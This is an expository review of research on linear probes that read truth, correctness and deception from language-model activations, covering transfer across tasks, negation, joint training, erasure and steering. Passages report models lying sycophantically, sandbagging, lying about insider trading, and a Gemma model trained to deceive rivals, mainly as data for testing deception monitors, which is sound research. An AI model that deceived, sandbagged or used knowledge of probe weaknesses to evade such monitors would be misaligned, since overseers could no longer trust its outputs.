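Some studies give the model a sentence and train a probe to tell whether the sentence is true. Others let the model answer a question and train a probe to tell whether the answer is correct. Marks and Tegmark do the first and explicitly exclude the second.

A probe trained to predict whether a model's answers are correct can do well by detecting difficulty or uncertainty, because the model makes most of its mistakes on hard questions. Researchers who write the sentences themselves can avoid this by pairing each city with both a right and a wrong country, so that difficulty doesn't predict the label. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports a probe trained on the last token of trivia questions, before Mistral-7B-Instruct had written anything. This probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with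 0.85 for a probe on the answer itself. Much of what a correctness probe detects may therefore have little to do with the truth of a particular answer.

The two labels can also disagree. Suppose a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia. A probe that perfectly reads what the model represents as true will accept the answer "Sydney", which counts as an error under the correctness label.

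### Negated sentences

Early truth probes failed on negated sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a type of probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had proposed earlier that year, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and applied it to the late layers of LLaMA 30B. They trained it on six topics, such as animals and companies, and tested it on a seventh. On scientific facts, accuracy was 0.81 to 0.83, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was 0.37 to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 0.53 to 0.60.

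A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 0.18 on the negated facts, so these probes were doing something more complicated. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that coincides with truth in the training sentences, and listed candidates such as "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". Better data can rule out some of these candidates but not all, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth is already settled. Even a probe that transferred perfectly between all the datasets in this section might be detecting what people commonly believe.

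### Transfer between topics

Marks and Tegmark had more success with simpler sentences and linear probes on LLaMA-2. They trained the probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and on similar sentences with "smaller than". In the 13B and 70B models, these probes were over 95% accurate at judging whether sentences about the meanings of Spanish words were true.

These probes detected more than plausible text. For negated translations, a sentence's truth had a correlation of −0.89 with the probability that the 70B model assigned to it. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind.

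The direction from the number comparisons also changed how the model judged the Spanish sentences. Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations of false sentences and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model treated them like true ones. In the 70B model, adding the direction computed as a difference of means scored 0.66, and subtracting it from true sentences scored 1.03. However, a direction computed from likely and unlikely text scored 0.68 when added and 0.27 when subtracted, so a fairly large effect doesn't require a direction for truth.

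In the 13B model, true and false "larger than" sentences separated in the opposite direction from true and false "smaller than" sentences, but in the 70B model both sets separated in the same direction. City sentences and their negations separated in opposite directions in the 13B model's early layers, at right angles in middle layers, and in the same direction in later layers. This resembles the reversal that Poulis and colleagues found in early layers of Llama-3.1. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like the association between a city and a country, and that later layers use it to compute truth.

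### How much of this transfer wording explains

A probe could also succeed because certain words occur more often in true sentences. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) tested this with classifiers that use only words, word pairs and short strings of letters, with no language model. A probe's score is evidence about the model's activations only if it exceeds the accuracy of these classifiers.

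Within single datasets, where guessing scores about 0.5, the floor was 0.46 for cities, 0.53 for companies and 0.65 for Spanish translations, but 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". A high score within either of the last two is therefore almost no evidence about the model. To test transfer, Garg trained the wording classifiers on one set of sentences and tested them on another, as Marks and Tegmark had done with their probes.

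| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than + smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities + negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Wording explains none of the success in the first two rows. Garg expresses this as the share of the available headroom that the probe recovers,

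$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}},$$

which is $(0.97 - 0.49)/0.51 \approx 0.94$ for the first row. This is strong evidence that the activations contain something that true sentences about numbers and true sentences about Spanish have in common.

In the last two rows, cues from the training sentences point to the opposite label in the test sentences. The phrase "than fifty" mostly occurs in true "larger than" sentences and in false "smaller than" sentences, so a classifier that relies on it gets every test sentence wrong. The 13B model's probe did almost as badly. In the cities row, some classifiers had memorised pairs such as Paris and France, and every pair reappears in the test set with "not" added and the label flipped.

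A probe trained on one kind of sentence can therefore fail even though a probe trained on both kinds transfers almost perfectly to a new topic. This fits the earlier example in which a shared direction exists but the probe misses it.

### Negation in more capable models

Bao and colleagues argue that whether a truth probe transfers depends more on the model than on the type of probe. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on their negations. In Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the choice of probe made little difference. Probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, so the probes did not create the separation between true and false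 statements.

Success here meant any AUROC above 0.5, so the counts show only that the ranking stopped being reversed. Model capability doesn't reliably predict transfer either. In Garg's table, results were better with the 70B model than with the 13B model on "smaller than" but worse on negated cities.

Bao and colleagues' probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, though less well for "or" on three topics. This is weaker evidence than the negation result, because the training data covered all the facts in the joined statements, and a probe that had memorised which facts were true could have scored well. Memorisation would have lowered its score on negations.

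### From statements to question answering

The same study tested whether probes trained only on statements could judge answers to questions. The probes scored better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered in its own words. Showing the model a few example questions and answers first generally helped, and including some wrong answers in the examples made almost no difference on MMLU.

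The TriviaQA result indicates how useful the transfer is. Of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, 55.29% were correct. Bao and colleagues kept the 80.26% of answers that the probe rated as probably true, and 64.06% of those were correct, so the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. A stricter threshold would have removed more wrong answers, but also some correct ones.

On MMLU, probes trained on statements generally outperformed probes trained on MMLU itself. This is surprising if the representation of truth is local to a task. It could mean that simple statements reveal a shared direction more clearly than exam questions do, or just that the MMLU probes had too few examples.

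### Correctness across seven tasks

The best-known evidence against a shared direction is about the model's own answers. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, used seven datasets:

- general questions (Natural Questions and SimpleQA)
- general questions with a passage to read (TriviaQA and SQuAD)
- biology questions (BioASQ)
- simple arithmetic (SVAMP) and longer word problems (GSM8K)

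Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered the questions, and another language model judged whether each answer was correct. Azizian and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset and tested each probe on all seven. Their main results use the last layer of Qwen at the token that ends the answer, and the other models and positions gave similar results.

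Across all pairs of tasks, most probes had much lower AUROCs on other tasks than on their own. The exceptions were the probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, three tasks that mostly require recalling facts. These probes transferred well to each other's tasks, but the biology and mathematics probes did not transfer well.

#### The angles between probes

Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the probes trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions had one above 0.7. Across the 42 combinations of training and test task, higher cosine similarity was correlated with a smaller drop in AUROC (r = 0.59), so cosine similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

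"Orthogonal" overstates this result, since even a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely between random directions in a space this large. The correlation also doesn't establish Azizian and colleagues' claim that the angle causes the failures. Different cues in the training data could cause both the angle and the failures, even if a shared direction exists.

Sparse probes, trained with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, performed about as well as the ordinary ones but relied on largely different coordinates from task to task. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their coordinates, but TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared over 30%.

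Low overlap is weak evidence of different directions, because training sparse probes on different datasets can select different coordinates that carry the same information. Suppose the activation is $(t, t)$, where $t$ is $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. Training on one dataset might produce the probe $(1, 0)$, and training on another might produce $(0, 1)$. These probes share no coordinates and have a cosine of zero, yet each works perfectly on both datasets. Interpreting the 15% requires comparing it with the overlap between two sparse probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset.

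In a two-dimensional map of the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters, while the difference between correct and wrong answers was much less visible. So the tasks occupy different regions, but they can still share a truth direction, as in the earlier example where only the threshold moved.

#### Training on the other tasks

A probe trained on one task might fail on others because it learned that task's peculiarities. To check, Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on six tasks together and tested it on the seventh. Its AUROC was still well below that of a probe trained on the seventh task. A more complex probe, with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chose between them, only matched the linear probe, even when the researchers tuned its settings on the test task.

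The next test was more generous. They took the six probes $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_6$ from the other tasks and looked for the best weighted sum,

$$\theta_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i \theta_i,$$

choosing the weights $\alpha_i$ with labelled examples from the seventh task. If the seventh task's direction were a mixture of the other six, this would find it. The result still fell short of the seventh task's own probe, so part of that probe's direction lies outside anything the other six can produce.

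But the task's own probe is too demanding a standard for testing whether a shared direction exists. It can use every cue that predicts correctness in that task, including cues unrelated to truth. If long answers to word problems are usually wrong, a GSM8K probe will use length. A perfect global truth direction would lack that cue and could score lower. So the gap between a transferred probe and the task's own probe combines the loss of local cues with any real failure to share a direction, and these tests don't separate the two.

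Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven tasks. It did only slightly worse than the separate probes and about as well as the sum of their weight vectors. They take this as a sign that the seven directions are perpendicular, since overlapping directions would interfere when added. But overlapping directions interfere only if they oppose each other, and seven identical vectors would also add up to a good probe. Other studies have found that joint training recovers a shared probe, and the next section examines whether such a probe reveals a shared direction.

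The failure matters to anyone using a probe on a new kind of question, whatever its cause. Azizian and colleagues tried to set thresholds so that probes would accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a task they had not been trained on. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. The most conservative method lowered the average to 9% but accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

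### Why the studies disagree

Other work on question answering also shows poor transfer. Orgad and colleagues tested ten datasets and found that probes transferred only between tasks requiring similar skills. Between tasks as different as trivia and sentiment analysis, the probes were no better than confidence scores computed from the model's output probabilities. Any transfer between such tasks may therefore reflect only general confidence. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares correctness directions from three benchmarks in five models and reports no cosine similarity above 0.31 between them.

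*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which probes trained on TruthfulQA, which pairs common misconceptions with correct answers, had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on the HaluEval benchmark. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the absolute cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was only 0.08. If HaluEval's correct and incorrect answers differed only along the HaluEval probe's direction, the TruthfulQA probe should have scored close to 0.5. A score of 0.18 suggests that the TruthfulQA probe also responds to something else that correlates with correct answers in one dataset and incorrect answers in the other.

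The choice of model doesn't explain why Bao and colleagues found more transfer than Azizian and colleagues, since both tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Their training data differed, with balanced statements in one study and the model's own answers in the other. Bao and colleagues also chose an early-middle layer, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread, while Azizian and colleagues used the last layer and one three quarters of the way through the model. Bao and colleagues would count an AUROC of 0.6 as a success, while Azizian and colleagues would usually count it as a large loss.

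### Removing cues from the model's answers

If local cues cause much of the failure, removing them should improve transfer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer. Let $c$ be $+1$ if the answer is correct and $-1$ if it is wrong, and let $q$ be $+1$ for "True" and $-1$ for "False". The probe has to predict $cq$, which is $+1$ when the added word is right. With equal numbers of all four combinations of $c$ and $q$, the probe can't predict $cq$ from an answer's length, style or difficulty alone.

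They trained small neural-network probes on TriviaQA with this design, and others with the usual labels. These are the AUROCs on two other sets of factual questions:

| Model | HaluEval, usual | HaluEval, balanced | PopQA, usual | PopQA, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

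Transfer improved in five of the six cases, and the average gain across all six was about 0.05. On TriviaQA itself, the balanced probes did slightly worse for Gemma and clearly worse for Llama, as one would expect if the usual labels let a probe use local cues. However, they did better for Qwen. The probes in the two designs also used different tokens, which could account for some of the improvement in transfer.

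Bhandari and colleagues found that linear probes did worse than neural network probes in five of the six transfer tests, and they conclude that a single direction misses part of the correctness signal. Their design makes this conclusion hard to judge. If the probed model represents $c$ and $q$ separately, a linear probe can't compute their product, just as no linear probe could combine polarity and association in the earlier example. A neural network probe can compute it, which may explain its advantage even if correctness itself has a direction.

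They also say their results rule out the possibility that models lack a transferable correctness signal. This holds only for factual recall, where Azizian and colleagues' probes already transferred fairly well. Nobody has yet tried the balanced design between trivia and arithmetic, where those probes failed to transfer.

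## Whether a shared truth direction exists despite failed transfer

A probe that fails to transfer may have missed a direction that works for both tasks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an example from a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained truth probes only on conversations with allies, where the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, and tested them on conversations with rivals. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained under one wording of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival conversations with that wording, while a probe trained under a different wording had an AUROC of 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes classified the ally conversations perfectly.

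The successful probe was trained without rival trials, so a direction that works in both settings exists, and the other probe did not find it. However, the prompt states the bit outright, so this direction may only encode a stored copy of it.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found something similar in more realistic data. They trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on lies about insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task). They then reduced the activations to 100 principal components, picked a few of these, and retrained the probe on the same role-playing data using only those components. These are the AUROCs:

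| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing data, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, components picked by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing data, components picked with test-task labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test task | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it looks. With 100 components to choose from, some will have weights of the right sign for the new task by luck, and the labels make it possible to pick those out. The second row doesn't have this problem, because the language model was given only example texts from the role-playing data. For insider trading at least, that data was enough to find a much better direction than the one ordinary training produced.

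### A general direction and one that flips with negation

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed in *Truth Is Universal* (2024) that probes fail on negated sentences because truth moves activations along two directions at once. With truth $t$ and polarity $s$ defined as before, their proposal amounts to

$$x \approx m + t\,g + ts\,p,$$

where $m$ is an average activation. The general direction $g$ separates true from false sentences whatever their polarity, while the separation along $p$ flips with negation. The earlier example $(t, 2ts)$ has this structure, with $g = (1, 0)$ and $p = (0, 2)$.

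The formula also predicts when transfer will fail. The difference of means on affirmative sentences is a multiple of $g + p$. On negated sentences, the true and false averages differ by $2(g - p)$, so the affirmative probe separates them by

$$(g + p) \cdot 2(g - p) = 2\left(\lVert g \rVert^2 - \lVert p \rVert^2\right).$$

The ranking is reversed whenever $p$ is longer than $g$, even if $g$ by itself would classify every sentence correctly.

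To find the general direction, Bürger and colleagues trained on both affirmative and negated sentences. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) describes the algorithm, which uses linear regression on the truth labels to find a truth direction and logistic regression to find a polarity direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences. The final probe uses only the activation's scores on these two directions. Including the polarity score lets the probe correct for a shift between affirmative and negated sentences, as $(1, -3)$ did in the third worked example.

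Bürger and colleagues analyzed only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 0.38 of this variance and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the flipping direction, whose share was falling.

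This fits the earlier finding that the affirmative probe ranks negated sentences in reverse in layers 4 to 10, where $p$ dominates, and correctly in the middle layers, where the general direction $g$ dominates. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a transitional stage in the model's computation and that the early layers haven't computed truth yet. The claim about the early layers is less certain, because $g$ still explains about 10% of the variance at layer 7. Training a probe on both affirmative and negated sentences at that layer would test whether a weak shared direction already exists.

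### Harder tasks and different instructions

Poulis and colleagues trained and tested probes on nine tasks. Three required recalling where cities are, three counting the cities in a list that are in a given country, and three checking arithmetic with one, two or three operations. Probes were almost perfect from the early to middle layers on the recall tasks, but became accurate only in much later layers on arithmetic and most of the counting. A researcher who compares tasks at one early layer could therefore conclude that they have different truth directions when they differ only in the layer at which probes become accurate.

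At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation arithmetic had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the three recall tasks. Sums and city locations share little wording, so the probe's transfer is good evidence of a shared direction.

Transfer to harder tasks was much worse. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The two-city task doesn't require real counting, since the model can check each city separately, and accuracy dropped as soon as the lists had three cities. Length also grows with difficulty in these datasets, so the five-city probe may be using different cues.

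Failed transfer is even weaker evidence about the direction when the arithmetic is hardest. In one version of the experiment, a probe trained on three-operation expressions scored only 0.59 on its own task. The truth direction explained 17% of the variance in activations for simple city sentences but 0.5% for these expressions. The model may not have computed whether the expressions were correct, in which case its activations contained no truth value for a probe to detect.

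The prompt also affected transfer. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the recall tasks, probes trained with and without the added text were almost perpendicular, and transfer between the two prompts dropped sharply at some layers. But the added text improved transfer from arithmetic to recall. The mean AUROC rose to 1.0 for probes trained on one-operation arithmetic and to 0.96 for those trained on two operations, which had transferred poorly without it.

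The question alone does not explain the changed angle. Without the final "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the original ones, and adding an irrelevant sentence and "Answer:" also changed them considerably. But the irrelevant sentence didn't improve transfer. One possible explanation is that, when asked a question, the model prepares the same kind of answer for every task, and the probes detect that answer.

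### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of statements, which were true or false by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirically, logically, within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or ethically. A language model generated about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types. The ethical statements came from an existing dataset of judgments about everyday actions.

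They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a science or mathematics question and then asked it again, adding a biography of an expert who favored a particular answer. They counted the response as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. In the honest cases, the expert favored the model's original answer. For "expectation-inverted" lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and they counted *true* statements as lies because they violated that instruction. They also used three existing benchmarks, covering insider trading, sandbagging and role-playing, for a total of ten datasets.

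Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. The probes for the five truth types also worked well on each other's datasets, and one trained on definitional truths reached 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying. A probe trained on all ten datasets did about as well on each as the best of the separate probes. Ying and colleagues conclude that the network has truth directions at every level of generality, from fully general to domain-specific, and that failed transfer means only that a probe missed the general ones.

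The labels in the expectation-inverted dataset are the opposite of literal truth, so a perfect probe for literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on it. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary truth types, so it partly tracked literal truth with the sign reversed.

The joint probe can't be measuring literal truth throughout, since it has to score true statements higher under ordinary prompts and false ones higher under prompts that call for dishonesty. It might measure whether a statement complies with the prompt, if the model represents that, or it might combine several unrelated directions.

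### Comparing probes on the data they score

Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is a poor way to compare two probes. Activations vary noticeably along fewer than 100 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Probe weights along the remaining directions change the angle between two probes but hardly affect their scores. They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

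$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the square roots are the standard deviations of those scores, so the formula gives their correlation. In the earlier example where the activation is $(t, t)$, the probes $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0, but their scores are identical, so their weighted cosine is 1.

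Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted the AUROC of a transferred probe with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs, even for definitional and empirical truth, between which probes transferred almost perfectly. This weakens Azizian and colleagues' argument that low cosines show separate truth directions.

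But the $R^2$ of 0.98 is not strong evidence for a shared direction either. If a dataset's own probe ranks its examples almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores correlate with that probe's scores will also rank them well. The weighted cosine is therefore mostly another measure of how well the probe transferred, and it doesn't show whether some third direction would have worked for both datasets.

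### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Probes transferred better to sycophantic lying in base models, which have not yet had the post-training that turns them into chat assistants. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements together and tested them on sycophancy. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 for their chat versions. They suggest that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this might explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison doesn't test that causal claim. In two Qwen models, the probe directions moved apart only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily, so part of the effect may depend on how they fitted the probes.

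*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports better transfer. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts distinguished true from false statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three chat or base models, though only 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes the weaker results of Ying and colleagues to probes that overfit details of each task. But Pandey used the same kind of probe, logistic regression on the full residual stream, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

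The difference in labels probably matters more. Pandey's sycophancy probes predict whether the user's claim is wrong, which is close to ordinary truth, while Ying and colleagues' probes predict whether the model has abandoned its own answer. A model could represent the first along its general truth direction and the second along a different one.

### What joint training can show

The success of jointly trained probes is the main evidence that sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying share a direction with the five truth types, but a joint probe can also succeed by summing unrelated directions. For example, if truth moves activations along $e_1$ in domain A and along a perpendicular direction $e_2$ in domain B, the probe $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ works in both, even though a probe trained only on A has an AUROC of 0.5 on B.

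Combining unrelated directions into one joint probe reduces accuracy somewhat. If $n$ domains have perpendicular directions, with equal separation and equal noise in every direction, and a separate probe for each domain has an AUROC of $\Phi(z)$, the joint probe has an AUROC of $\Phi(z/\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ten unrelated domains, an AUROC of 0.999 would fall to about 0.84. The joint probe's strong results seem to rule this out. But the five truth types already transfer to each other, so a joint probe might need to combine only about three directions. The AUROC would then fall from 0.999 to 0.96, which is hard to distinguish from the score of a general direction.

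The objection doesn't apply to transfer between the five truth types, because each probe was trained on only one type. If the types had perpendicular directions, a probe trained on definitional statements would have had an AUROC of 0.5 on empirical ones, not 0.99. However, the types might share a cue other than truth. In the four generated types, the researchers made many of the false statements by adding "not" or "no" to true ones, so negation may predict falsehood in all four. A classifier that uses only wording, like the ones Garg used, would show how much this matters. The ethical statements are a better check because their truth depends on the action described, and probes transferred to those too.

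The weaker transfer to sycophancy in base models suggests that the truth direction is partly shared, and the objection doesn't apply to this evidence either. In chat models, where transfer mostly failed, joint training is almost the only evidence left for a shared direction. The joint experiment held out individual examples from each dataset but never a whole domain. Training on the other nine datasets and testing on sycophancy would show whether the joint direction extends to a kind of lying it wasn't fitted to.

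### What concept erasure adds

Concept erasure removes information about a label from activations. Ying and colleagues used it in two ways to look for directions that differ in how general they are. The first is a two-stage version of iterative nullspace projection. A researcher trains a probe, removes its unit direction $v$ from every activation by replacing $x$ with $x - (v \cdot x)v$, and trains a new probe on the results. Repeating this produces a series of perpendicular directions.

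In the first stage, they trained on all domains together and then on smaller groups of related domains, removing each direction as they found it. In the second, they trained on one domain at a time. The first five directions from training on all domains together were highly accurate across the domains. The directions from the second stage mostly worked in their own domain and were close to chance elsewhere.

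Finding five general directions does not rule out the sum-of-directions objection, because each could be a different sum if every domain has several truth-related directions. The two-domain example has only one per domain. Removing $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ there leaves truth moving activations along $(e_1 - e_2)/2$ in A and along $(e_2 - e_1)/2$ in B. These are exactly opposite, so no second direction could work for both. A single direction common to all domains would also leave nothing for a second probe to find, so the result suggests that each domain has several truth-related directions. A logistic probe can also tilt away from noise, in which case removing the probe's direction leaves part of the original truth direction for the next round to find.

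The second stage shows that each dataset contains predictive information the others lack. That information could reflect a distinct kind of truth or a quirk of how the researchers built the dataset.

Their other method, LEACE, changes activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict a chosen label better than chance. Ying and colleagues used it to erase one truth type at a time, then retrained probes on the rest. These probes still worked almost perfectly on their own data, so the remaining types can't all depend on one common direction. But some of the probes stopped transferring to other unerased types.

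This second finding is good evidence of sharing, and it doesn't depend on joint training. If every type had its own perpendicular direction, erasing empirical truth could not affect transfer between two other types. The pattern varied with the type erased, which suggests that some directions are common to several types but not all. The shared information could still be a cue such as negation, so the experiment is better evidence that the datasets overlap than of what the overlapping directions mean.

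### Steering along general and specific directions

To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions that they had not used to find them. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{incorrect}).$$

The effects were small. On average, domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 and the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 1.05 and 0.93, respectively. The domain-specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely but increased the wrong answer's probability more.

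Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the output. This explanation doesn't fit easily with the result. The effects of small steering vectors add, so if each specific direction helps, their sum should too. Their erasure procedure also makes the specific directions perpendicular to the general one, so the general one can't be a sum of them.

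Their other suggestion seems more plausible. The general direction also has to capture sycophancy, and the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the difference even more than the general one did. The questions tested only factual knowledge, which favors the fact-specific directions. The experiment gives a reason to prefer those for steering factual answers, but it doesn't show that the general direction fails to track truth.

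### Holding out whole tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained linear probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on eight datasets from three held-out tasks: answering short questions, summarizing texts and completing sentences. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 51% to 54% accuracy on these eight datasets, where guessing would score 50%. Probes trained on the varied data were about 70% accurate in LLaMA-2-7B-chat and as high as 77% in Mistral-7B.

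Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if each task has its own misleading cues and only training on a range of tasks can cancel them out.

A sum of unrelated directions can't explain the result, because accuracy would stay at 50% on a new task with its own perpendicular direction. But the researchers used language models to write many of the false answers, which may share stylistic features across tasks, and a shared cue like this could explain the result. The probe's input combined the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers, so the probe's direction isn't in a single layer's activation space. Probes on the residual stream were at least three percentage points less accurate.

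Azizian and colleagues also held out a task and found that their joint probe did much worse than a probe trained on that task. The two results are compatible, since one compares the joint probe with guessing and the other compares it with a probe that can use every local cue. The size of this second gap also depends on the type of probe. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets, logistic regression improved from 69% to 79%, but the difference of means improved only from 70% to 72%. Much of the advantage of a task's own probe may therefore come from fitting local cues, which a difference of means does less readily.

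For deception, the benefit of specialized probes seems to be larger. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that a single universal probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, which inflates the second figure, but tests on synthetic data suggest a similar gain is possible when the type is known in advance. Even if all types of deception share a direction, a probe built for one type can also use cues specific to that type.

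## How representations change within a conversation

The studies so far mostly compared directions across different statements or tasks. In a conversation, researchers can instead keep the statement the same and change only the text before it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers at the start of a conversation. A few messages later, the same direction ranked some of those answers in the opposite order.

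### The margin score

A language model generated yes/no questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was true, which balanced the sets between "yes" and "no". Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

For each question, they wrote "Yes" or "No" into the model's own turn and recorded the residual stream at that word. The probe could therefore score both answers, including the one the model would not have given. They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions and kept the other 10% for testing. Their measure is

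$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^-$ is the other answer, and $\phi$ is the probe's score $w \cdot x + b$.

The constant $b$ cancels, so an equal shift in all the scores, like the moving threshold in the third worked example, can't make the margin negative. A general shift towards "yes" can't either, because it cancels over a balanced set. A negative margin means that the non-factual answers now score higher overall, although a few questions with extreme scores could dominate the sum.

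### Opposite day

The first context had three exchanges. The user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The model then gave wrong answers to two sample questions. After the first exchange, the direction separated factual from non-factual answers much less well, and by the third the margin was negative. A direction for ethical answers also reversed. Qwen3 14B, from a different model family, showed the same two reversals, with more noise.

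Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give. In an empty context, that is also the factual answer, so a probe can't learn to separate the two from the training data. Jayabahu calls this problem perfect aliasing. It can almost completely reverse a probe's results, as it did in the ally-and-rival game, where a version of Gemma-2-9B rewarded for deceiving rivals lied to them every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals at the last layer, while a probe trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.

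Lampinen and colleagues used the same remedy, refitting the direction on a training set that included opposite-day versions of the generic questions, still labelled by the real facts. The results below use this refitted direction, though the original behaved similarly.

### Flips during longer conversations

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, taken from an earlier paper, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The right answers to some of the consciousness questions are disputable, so the chakras conversation is the clearer test.

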